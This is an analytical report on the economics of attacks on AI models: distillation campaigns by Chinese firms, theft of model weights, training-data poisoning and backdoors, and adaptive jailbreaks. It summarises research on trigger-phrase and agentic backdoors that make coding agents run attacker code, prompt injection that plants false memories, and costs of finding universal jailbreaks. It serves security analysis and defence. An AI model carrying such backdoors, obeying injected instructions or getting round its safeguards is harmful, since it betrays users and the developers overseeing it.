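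Queries are the main cost of distillation. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026 produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, the words and word-pieces that a model reads and writes. Those tokens would have cost $2.25 million to $6 million at an illustrative price of $15 per million.

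Paying an insider to steal the weights would probably cost no more than that. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's pay at OpenAI or Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, so even ten years' pay is small compared with the cost of a training run. Finding someone who has the right access and will risk prison is harder than paying them. A rival can also hire researchers legally and benefit from what they know.

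| Route | Cost | Time | What the rival gets | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Hundreds of millions of dollars, plus experiments | Months to years | Its own model, and the knowledge to make the next one | Falling behind |
| Wait for open weights | Almost nothing | About seven months | A complete model, but not the best | Developers may stop publishing |
| Distil | A few million dollars for the campaigns reported in February 2026 | Weeks to months | Some of the model's abilities | Account bans, possibly sanctions |
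| Recruit an insider | Perhaps a few million dollars | Months | Methods and plans, possibly weights | Prosecution |
| Steal the weights | Up to $10 million for an ordinary state operation, $1 billion for a top priority | A year or more | An exact copy of one model | Exposure, sanctions or retaliation |

The cost and time estimates for insiders and theft are rough because they are based on salaries and RAND's assumptions about attackers rather than on known operations.

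### The distillation campaigns

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to compete with OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost about $6 million to train. Just Security dates suspicions of distillation to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, which lets software send requests to a model.

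Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gave much more detail. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers, who replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers.

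DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces examples that can teach another model to reason. It also had Claude grade answers so that the grades could guide another model's training. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

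Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns through internet addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The evidence is fairly specific, but it comes from a competitor and outsiders can't check it.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that on 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum accusing mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". He promised to share intelligence with American companies. In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026).

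SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a joint advisory that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published on 8 September. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They said StepFun had spread its requests over pools of employee accounts, and MiniMax had used prompt injection to try to convince Anthropic's coding tool that it was a MiniMax product. When a provider blocked one route, the companies' systems switched to another automatically.

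The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the agencies gave no direct evidence that the government directed the campaigns.

Anthropic released larger figures that month. The table compares them with February's. The later figures come from the summary in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

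| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not in the summary |
| Z.AI | None reported | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
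| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The periods differ, and Anthropic may simply have got better at detecting distillation, so the table doesn't show how fast the practice grew.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory groundless the next day. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). None of the six companies answered requests for comment (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The charge of a double standard has some merit, since American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers for training on copyrighted work, but it doesn't address the fraudulent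 accounts.

### How much distillation contributed

The US agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Several researchers think this greatly overstates its importance.

Lambert accepted in February that 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but he thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. His estimate for DeepSeek may be out of date, because the DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic reported in September was about 80 times larger.

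Lambert's more lasting objection, in *How distillation is used today*, is that distillation matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning. Distilled examples are most useful early in training, when a model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. The attempts have to be the model's own, so a company can't buy them from a rival's API. He also thinks Fable 5 came too late to have influenced Moonshot's Kimi K3, although the agencies said Moonshot had used it to train that model.

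Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation could therefore narrow the gap between Chinese and American companies without closing it. The evidence is patchy, but includes DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) scored 62.1% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with R1's 71.5%. Another with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8%.

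CNAS argues that well-funded companies in a fierce market wouldn't run distillation campaigns if they weren't worthwhile. That is reasonable, but a campaign costing a few million dollars would be worthwhile even if it improved a model only slightly. Measuring the improvement directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and nobody outside the companies has what they would need to do that.

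Some indirect evidence comes from Z.AI, which missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. This suggests that distillation mattered to at least one company's schedule. But the claim comes from one anonymous source, and Z.AI still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week.

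The evidence suggests that distillation is more a useful shortcut than the core of the companies' strategy. Even the White House memorandum said that distilled models don't match the performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes this, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. If he is right, the companies have less need to steal weights than the memorandum implies.

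### Why a cheap substitute delays theft

If a company can already distil a rival's model, stealing the weights gains it only the extra value of a full copy. Suppose a full copy would be worth $500 million to the company and distillation already provides $300 million of that. The copy then adds $200 million. If a theft has a 10% chance of success, its expected gain is $20 million, so an operation that costs $30 million isn't worthwhile. If new safeguards cut the value of distillation to $100 million, the copy adds $400 million, the expected gain rises to $40 million and the same operation becomes worthwhile. These figures are invented, but they show that theft can become worthwhile without getting any easier.

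Developers can make distillation less useful by hiding a model's reasoning, because a student model learns much less from the final answers alone. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, which was a way to extract the reasoning. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's early results showed distillers getting 90% to 99% less data. Losing 90% of the data may not mean losing 90% of its value, since distillers can choose their remaining queries more carefully. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1.

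Account checks mainly raise the price of access. Resellers expect bans, and CNAS found one that lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses. They also spread the cost of getting around the checks over many customers, as sellers of rented exploit kits do. A developer that identifies a distiller can quietly give it worse answers, as the September advisory recommends, but may mistakenly do the same to an innocent customer.

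Withholding a model from release would do the most to end distillation, since outsiders couldn't train on its answers. Anthropic came close to this with Claude Mythos Preview, although the Discord group still got in. Lambert doubts that developers will stop selling API access altogether, because the business matters too much to them. But a developer can sell one model and keep a stronger one for its own staff. A rival would need a break-in or an insider to get the stronger model, so it would probably be the first one worth stealing.

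Companies that can't distil American models may choose something easier than theft. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distil* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent companies, while Chinese suppliers of training data grow to meet the demand. Lambert adds that a smaller model is often a better teacher than the most powerful one, and that open-weight models may be easier to distil. Turning to these alternatives would be a sideways move, like those of card fraudsters and malware gangs, and is probably a more likely first response than theft.

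### What a stolen copy is worth

A thief needs chips to run a stolen model. Developers don't publish the sizes of most closed models, but Z.AI designed GLM-5.5 with about 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model that size take up 3 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 11 Nvidia B300 chips. A thief might rent 16 to leave room for the model's working memory. The Business Times gives a price of $7.19 an hour per chip for late November 2026, so 16 chips would cost about $115 an hour, or $1 million a year.

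A company could easily pay that for one running copy, and so could some criminal groups. Serving millions of customers would take vastly more chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power in overseas data centres, which makes it harder for them to run a stolen model on that scale. The rule also makes it harder for them to train a model of their own, and stealing weights avoids that training. Chip controls therefore make stolen weights less valuable for running a large service but more valuable as a starting point for further work.

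The value of stolen weights also falls with time. Suppose a copy earns its thief $20 million a month until an equally good open-weight model appears, and the thief needs two months to get it running. If open models are seven months behind, the thief has five useful months, worth $100 million. The copy is worth $200 million if the gap is twelve months and $20 million if it is three. Open-weight models make closed ones less attractive to steal because they make stolen copies obsolete sooner. The developer's next release can do the same if customers switch to it.

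Stolen weights stay valuable longer for some uses. A copy without refusals remains useful to anyone whose requests the developer would block. The thief can also distil it without limits or account bans, and see the model's exact probabilities for each next token, which most APIs hide. A hostile state could test the copy in private to look for inputs that would also fool the original. A military or intelligence agency might keep using a model long after companies had switched to newer ones, if it did one secret task well.

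### How much protection the weights have

The cost of stealing a model's weights depends on which attackers the developer has prepared for. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sets a security level for each of the five classes of attacker that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also used in 2026. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 should stop opportunistic professionals, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the leading states, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations. RAND judged in 2024 that reaching level 5 would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

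When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its security should stop most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders and states that target the company specifically from that claim. That is roughly RAND's level 3, without full protection against insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND's level 2 for models that could greatly help cyberattackers and level 4 for those that could fully automate AI research, but these recommendations don't show what protection a model actually has. Both statements are more than a year old, so either company's security may have improved since.

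The file's size gives some protection at any level. Sending 3 terabytes over a 100-megabit connection takes almost three days, so a developer that limits and monitors outgoing traffic has a good chance of noticing a careless thief.

### Thefts of weights and of other secrets

The publicly known losses of model weights involved small companies or people who already had access. In October 2022 intruders broke into NovelAI, which sells AI writing and image tools, and copies of its image model soon circulated online. In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA, which Meta had given only to approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral said that a customer's employee had leaked a version of one of its older models.

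Thieves have also taken information about how companies build models. Axios notes that in 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The New York Times reported the same year that in 2023 an intruder had read OpenAI employees' discussions of their technology on an internal forum, but had not reached the systems that held the models. Methods can be more useful than weights to a company with enough chips, because they also help it build later models.

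The distillation accusations of 2026 concern models' answers rather than their weights, so they are not evidence that any of the six companies broke in. The lack of a public case against a state is only weak evidence that no state has stolen weights. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so it is harder to notice than a theft of money, and a state can run the copy where no outsider will see it.

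### Who has reached the break-even point?

Stealing model weights is probably not yet worthwhile for criminals who want to use or sell a model. They can run an open-weight model for free or use a stolen API key, and a buyer for a famous stolen model would be hard to find and risky to deal with. Extortion is more plausible because a gang that threatens to publish the weights can make money from the developer without needing chips, customers or a lasting lead over open models. The gang would still have to get past security designed to stop groups like it, and would have about $1 million to spend, so a smaller developer with a valuable model and weaker security is a more likely victim.

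For companies, distilling a rival's model has made much more sense than stealing its weights. Just Security's article describes the expected benefit of distillation as high and the expected penalty as near zero, and as of October 2026 the United States had not put the accused companies on its trade blacklist over distillation. Breaking in to steal weights would be a much clearer crime, and a company that did it could lose its foreign customers and suppliers. The safeguards of late 2026 bring Chinese developers closer to the point where theft would be worthwhile, especially for models that their rivals never release. But they can still train on open models, buy data and hire researchers, so theft is probably still not worthwhile for most of them.

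A state can break even with a much smaller chance of success. If it values a copy at $300 million, a plausible cost for a training run, a $10 million operation breaks even at about a 3.3% chance of success. Whether $10 million is enough to achieve that chance depends on the developer's security. A $1 billion operation would cost more than the copy is worth at that valuation, so a government would need another reason to attempt it, such as a model that finds security flaws no other model can find.

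China's armed forces already buy systems built on DeepSeek's models, which are presumably good enough for many purposes. Theft makes the most sense when a model has exceptional military or intelligence value and its developer keeps it private. Stealing such a model is probably already worthwhile for the few states able to do it, whether or not any of them has tried.

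## When would poisoning training data be worthwhile?

Planting poisoned data is much cheaper than stealing model weights, but the attacker has far less control over the result. The data may never reach a training set, and a backdoor that gets into a model may have to survive for months before anyone can use it. The chance of a return is probably too small for most criminals, even though the poisoned data itself can cost less than $1,000. Poisoning makes more sense for attackers who want influence or damage rather than money, for states that are willing to wait, and for anyone who can skip most of the uncertain steps by publishing a backdoored model.

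### What it costs to plant the data

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could change the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether an outsider could do so in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They searched ten image datasets, distributed as lists of web addresses, for expired domains that anyone could buy. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset, which is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M.

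An attacker may need far fewer images. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, all from domains that would have cost at most $1,000 in total, and trained a model on that copy. In 60% of attempts, the model misclassified a particular picture in the way they intended. They also bought a few of the expired domains and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

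The researchers found no sign that anyone had poisoned a collection this way. In one collection, a domain's new owner had replaced the images, but only to show adverts. Six of the ten collections have since adopted checks that reveal whether a file has changed, so the $60 price is partly out of date. Three collections published after the paper first appeared still lacked such checks.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), including researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a hidden behavior in a language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach each model to produce gibberish whenever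 it saw a trigger phrase.

Poisoning the training data with 250 documents worked at every model size tested, though 100 documents were not enough. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

Gibberish output is easy to measure but of little use to a criminal. Souly and her colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they don't know whether the same number of documents would be enough for larger models or more harmful behaviour. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly faded with further training on clean text. Anthropic also points out that the attacker's main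 problem has always been getting documents into the training set, rather than the number required.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more useful backdoor. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data, the huge body of text from which a model first learns, and then used clean data to train each model as an agent that runs commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) did so at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests.

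That took about 500,000 documents. They made up 0.1% of the training text, or 100 million tokens, which would cost $1,500 to write at an illustrative $15 per million. Placing them where a developer will collect them is much harder. For a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the same share would be 50 million documents. Nobody yet knows whether an attack like this needs a fixed share of the data or, as with gibberish, a fixed number of documents.

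An attacker who can reach the data for fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of examples, needs far less. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the number of poisoned examples fixed and changed only which ones they used, and the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. They found effective sets by repeatedly training and testing a model, which took about 76 hours on one graphics chip for a small test case. They estimated that this kind of search costs roughly $75 to $150. Even at $7.19 an hour, the late-2026 price of a much newer chip, 76 hours would cost about $550.

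These sets contained nine examples at most, but the attacker must get exactly those examples into the victim's data, which companies usually assemble privately. Attackers are also at a disadvantage if they don't know the victim's model. When the researchers tried their best sets on nine other models, these beat random sets on six of the models for two of the behaviours, and on only four for the third. The researchers didn't test the sets against active defences.

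### Where the return is lost

A poisoner earns nothing unless a series of steps controlled by other people all go the poisoner's way. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured the first of these steps for comments left on other people's websites. It found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the filters of one openly documented training pipeline. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%, or one page in 750.

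At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need far fewer, and software can post comments automatically. But Graf and her colleagues took the target of 250 from the gibberish experiment, where a document averaged 1,680 tokens. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain much less poison. They didn't post any comments on live websites, where spam defences might have stopped many of them. They ruled out online adverts because an advert's text doesn't appear in the version of the page that Common Crawl stores.

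Later training can then weaken whatever the model learned. Graf and colleagues taught small models to prefer one company to a rival, such as Citroën to Renault. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) instead planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, and reports that then training the model on clean examples of preferred and rejected answers switched the backdoor off. The table shows how much the results vary.

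| Experiment | Poison | Intended behaviour | Result after clean later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents | Gibberish | Not tested |
| Graf and colleagues, largest model | 0.1% of training text | Preferring one company | Effect fell from 19 percentage points to 2.6 |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 0.1%, about 500,000 documents | Running the attacker's program when a common kind of text appears | Worked on 92.7% of requests |
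| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 0.1%, about 500,000 documents | The same, when a rare string appears | Worked on 10.5% of requests |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 0.0005%, 2,500 documents | The same, when a rare string appears | Worked on 1.4% of requests |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | 2% of the examples that teach refusal | Misbehaving after a trigger phrase | Switched off |

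The effect of model size is also unclear. The preference for a company faded more in larger models, but the backdoor in the agents worked better in larger ones. All of these models are tiny by commercial standards, so an attacker can't learn much from them about whether a backdoor would survive in a leading product.

The intended victim must then use the poisoned model, and the trigger must appear in the model's input. If the trigger is a rare string, the attacker has to put it in a web page or document that the victim's agent will read. An attacker who can do that can often use prompt injection instead, so the backdoor is worth the extra effort only where injected instructions no longer work. The more dangerous trigger in Hu and her colleagues' experiment was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. The path would occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker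 wouldn't need to plant it.

Finally, the attacker has to make money from a model that may come out many months after they plant the poisoned data. By then the victim may have changed products, or the stolen access may be worth less. The attacker also finds out whether the poisoning worked only after the release, and has to wait for another training run to try again, whereas someone sending phishing emails learns within hours which ones work.

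To see how these losses add up, suppose a criminal wants a future coding assistant to install password-stealing software at cryptocurrency companies. Success would bring in $10 million, and writing and spreading the poisoned documents would cost $50,000. The probabilities are invented.

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| The developer collects enough of the documents | 50% |
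| Enough of them survive filtering | 40% |
| The backdoor survives later training | 20% |
| The developer releases the model without noticing the backdoor | 50% |
| An intended victim uses the model and sets off the trigger | 30% |
| The attacker gets away with the money | 50% |
| **All six** | **0.3%** |

Each step has at least a one-in-five chance of success, but the whole plan succeeds only about once in 330 attempts. Its expected gain is $30,000 before costs, so the criminal loses $20,000 on average. This result is very sensitive to the guesses. If each probability were 1.5 times as high, the overall chance would be 3.4% and the expected gain about $340,000.

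The example also includes only one developer. Common Crawl supplies nearly all the documents in several open training sets, so one round of planting could reach more than one model. That would spread the fixed cost over more targets, as happens when someone writes an exploit for popular software. Even so, the criminal would choose poisoning only if they preferred a small chance of money next year to phishing the same companies this week.

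### Cheaper ways to mislead a model

An attacker who only wants a chatbot to repeat something false usually doesn't need to poison its training data. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false page can affect them as soon as the search finds it. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes how a Reddit group with 46,000 followers got the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. Wilkowski's *AI poisoning* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Google's AI Overviews were still describing a cat that wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese.

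The headline about "lobotomising" AI probably overstates what the Reddit group did. A search summary draws on pages that the model reads while answering, so a false summary doesn't show that anyone changed the model. The false summary may disappear when the page does. A few weeks of false answers may be enough for a seller of supplements or a fraudster with a fake customer-service number, and getting them takes little more than writing the page.

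Propaganda networks may be trying to influence both what chatbots learn in training and what they find by searching. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites, about a third of the time. The sites get few human visitors, which led some researchers to suspect that they were meant to get into AI training data. A later academic test found that chatbots repeated such claims much less often, and mainly on subjects that reliable sites had barely covered. Neither result shows whether the chatbots learned the claims in training or found them by searching. The network's owners have little reason to care which, because the same article can reach chatbots by both routes.

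Assistants that remember things between conversations offer another shortcut. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the assistant save a false note about what the user wants or trusts, which then affects later answers. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that about 30 companies had put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, telling visitors' assistants to remember the company as a trusted source. These were ordinary businesses looking for customers, and they evidently already consider this kind of manipulation worth the small effort it takes.

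| Method | When it takes effect | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| False web page | When a chatbot's search finds it | While the page stays in the results | People who ask about that subject |
| False memory | At once | Until the user or provider deletes it | One user |
| Poisoned pretraining data | Usually months later | Possibly as long as people use the model | Users who set off the trigger |
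| Backdoored downloadable model | When somebody runs it | Until they replace it | People who download it |

A marketer promoting a brand would get much more from a well-placed Reddit thread than from poisoning training data. When Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training text, their largest model moved only 2.6 percentage points towards the favoured company after clean fine-tuning.

### Publishing a backdoored model

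An attacker can avoid most of the uncertainty by training the backdoor into a model and offering it for download. The attacker then doesn't have to get past anyone's crawler or filters, and can test the backdoor before publishing. In the invented example, only the last three steps remain, which raises the chance of success from 0.3% to 7.5%. Even if far fewer people use the model and the prize is only $1 million, the expected gain is $75,000, which exceeds the same $50,000 cost.

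Such an attacker would have many possible victims, since nearly half of the practitioners in the survey by Grosse and colleagues further trained models from third parties. That further training might weaken the backdoor, but many people run downloaded models unchanged. It would be harder to get anyone to choose an unknown publisher's model when well-known companies give good ones away. To attract users, the attacker could copy a popular model and advertise the copy as a faster or less restricted version.

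Attackers could gain more from poisoning a coding agent than a chatbot, because a coding agent can run programs. A backdoor in a chatbot can usually only produce bad text, which somebody still has to act on. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

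A demonstration in November 2026 showed how such a backdoor could get past a buyer's tests. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes work by the security company CertiK, which altered a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Computers vary slightly in how they handle extremely small numbers, and CertiK made the model's behaviour depend on that variation. Given the same greeting, the model replied politely on an Nvidia server, but on a MacBook it had an agent open the calculator.

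Opening a calculator is harmless, but an attacker could substitute a harmful command if the agent had permission to run it. A company that tested the model on its servers could find nothing wrong and then give it to employees with laptops. There is no public evidence that criminals have used the technique, and they have little need for it while most people don't test downloaded models for backdoors. They can also disguise an ordinary malicious file as a model, which is easier because it needs no machine learning. Backdoored weights become more attractive as scanners get better at catching those files.

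### Which attackers would gain first?

Poisoning becomes worthwhile first for people who don't need a trigger, a particular victim or a way to collect money. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports on one such project, which gives website owners faulty code to hide in their pages for AI companies to collect. Its members write on their website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and volunteers bear most of the cost. They may not do much damage, because large models tolerate a lot of random error in their training data and developers can filter out known sources. But activists may think the attempt worthwhile even if it fails.

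Propagandists are in a similar position. They publish their articles anyway, so any influence on a model's training requires almost no extra work.

Among attackers who want money, those who already target software developers probably have the most to gain. The thieves who robbed Binance in October 2026 reached its engineers through tampered software and fake job interviews, and a backdoored model or dataset would fit easily into such an operation. They would presumably use one where an ordinary malicious package no longer worked. Insiders also have an advantage, because a contractor who writes fine-tuning examples can poison the data directly. Muhamed and his colleagues' results suggest that a handful of well-chosen examples could be enough in a small dataset.

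The long wait matters less to a state, and a successful attack can be worth much more to it. With the 0.3% chance of success and $50,000 cost from the example, a state agency would break even if it valued access to the target's computers at about $17 million. Phishing would usually still be the better first choice, but planting documents is cheap enough that the agency could do both, and the documents are unlikely to alert the target.

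Mass criminals would be the last attackers to find poisoning worthwhile, because they need quick, repeatable income, and poisoning is slow and gives them no way to correct mistakes. They might take it up once somebody sells access to models that already contain a working backdoor, much as they rent exploits that other people developed.

A successful attack could easily go unseen. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents in Hu and her colleagues' experiment almost never misbehaved. Before their later training, the largest poisoned models scored 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. A company whose agent ran a malicious command might discover that a password was stolen and blame ordinary malware. A false recommendation looks like any other chatbot mistake, and a state might keep a backdoor for years without using it. Finding a backdoor may not solve the problem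 either. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), which proposes rewriting training data to remove poison, notes that nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a backdoor that a deployed model learned in fine-tuning.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. When Carlini, Jagielski and their colleagues looked for real attacks, they could check only two image collections, and only for bought domains. Nobody has published a comparable search of the text used to train the leading language models.

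## When do attackers need adaptive jailbreaks?

Attackers need an adaptive jailbreak only when a well-defended model can do something valuable for them that a less protected model can't. Few attackers seem to have needed one so far. The best safeguards of 2026 take thousands of dollars or hours of expert work to defeat, but one leading model cost only $58 to break in July of that year, and open-weight models need little or no jailbreaking.

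### Why most misusers get by without one

Developers try to block only part of what misusers want. Anthropic protects Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous cybersecurity work. Those classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, although separate ones check for some related activities. A scammer's email can look much like a marketer's, so a fraudster may only have to reword a request to get a useful answer.

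Protection is uneven even where developers try to provide it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, some models answered malicious requests in a protected category without any jailbreak, and jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

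An attacker can also split a task into parts that each look harmless. This takes knowledge more than money, because someone has to plan the parts and combine the answers. An experienced malware author can do this but needs the model less, while a novice who depends on the model may not know how to divide the task.

A stolen account doesn't weaken the safeguards, but the attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. Some accounts also come with fewer safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, Fable 5 for the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected organisations, and it did the same with version 5.1 in September. A thief with a Mythos login would have far fewer safeguards to bypass.

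Users of an open-weight model can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any monitoring. The developer can't ban them or patch the copies they have downloaded.

An adaptive jailbreak therefore helps an attacker only as far as it outperforms the best of these alternatives. Someone who wants phishing emails or help with ordinary code probably gains almost nothing from one.

### What the best safeguards cost to defeat

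UK AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. It compared two leading models, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. Its experts broke the older model in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The newer model took them more than seven hours, and they had to invent a new jailbreak.

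This increase doesn't apply to all models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a tester said a jailbreak took around 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and five hours for others'. UK AISI also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks. Models become harder to jailbreak when developers spend money on safeguards, so attackers can expect some very capable models to remain easy to break.

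Stronger safeguards first eliminate the jailbreaks that people copy from one another. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Disguising requests in fixed ways almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's replies. Similarly, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that most defences that had withstood fixed tests failed against adaptive attacks.

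The attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 came from an open-source toolkit, so someone without much skill can run an adaptive attack. The cost then depends mainly on how many attempts the software needs.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California, estimated that cost in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks and used software to recombine them into several hundred thousand prompts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, then calculated what an attacker with the same software would spend to find one. The table compares their results with those of other tests.

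| Model and test | Subject | Effort | Universal jailbreak found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older of two models, UK AISI | Biology | 10 minutes of expert time | Yes |
| Newer of the two, UK AISI | Biology | More than 7 hours of expert time | Yes |
| GPT-5.5, UK AISI, 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours | Yes |
| Grok 4.5, FAR.AI, July 2026 | All subjects tested | $58 ($24 for cyberattacks alone) | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, FAR.AI, July 2026 | Weapons and cyberattacks | Under $300 | Yes |
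| GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI, July 2026 | Weapons and cyberattacks | Estimated at more than $14,000 | No |
| Fable 5, FAR.AI, July 2026 | Weapons and cyberattacks | Estimated at more than $14,000 | No |
| Fable 5, several teams before its June 2026 release | Mainly cyberattacks | Thousands of hours in total | No |

The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't confirm how well the final version worked.

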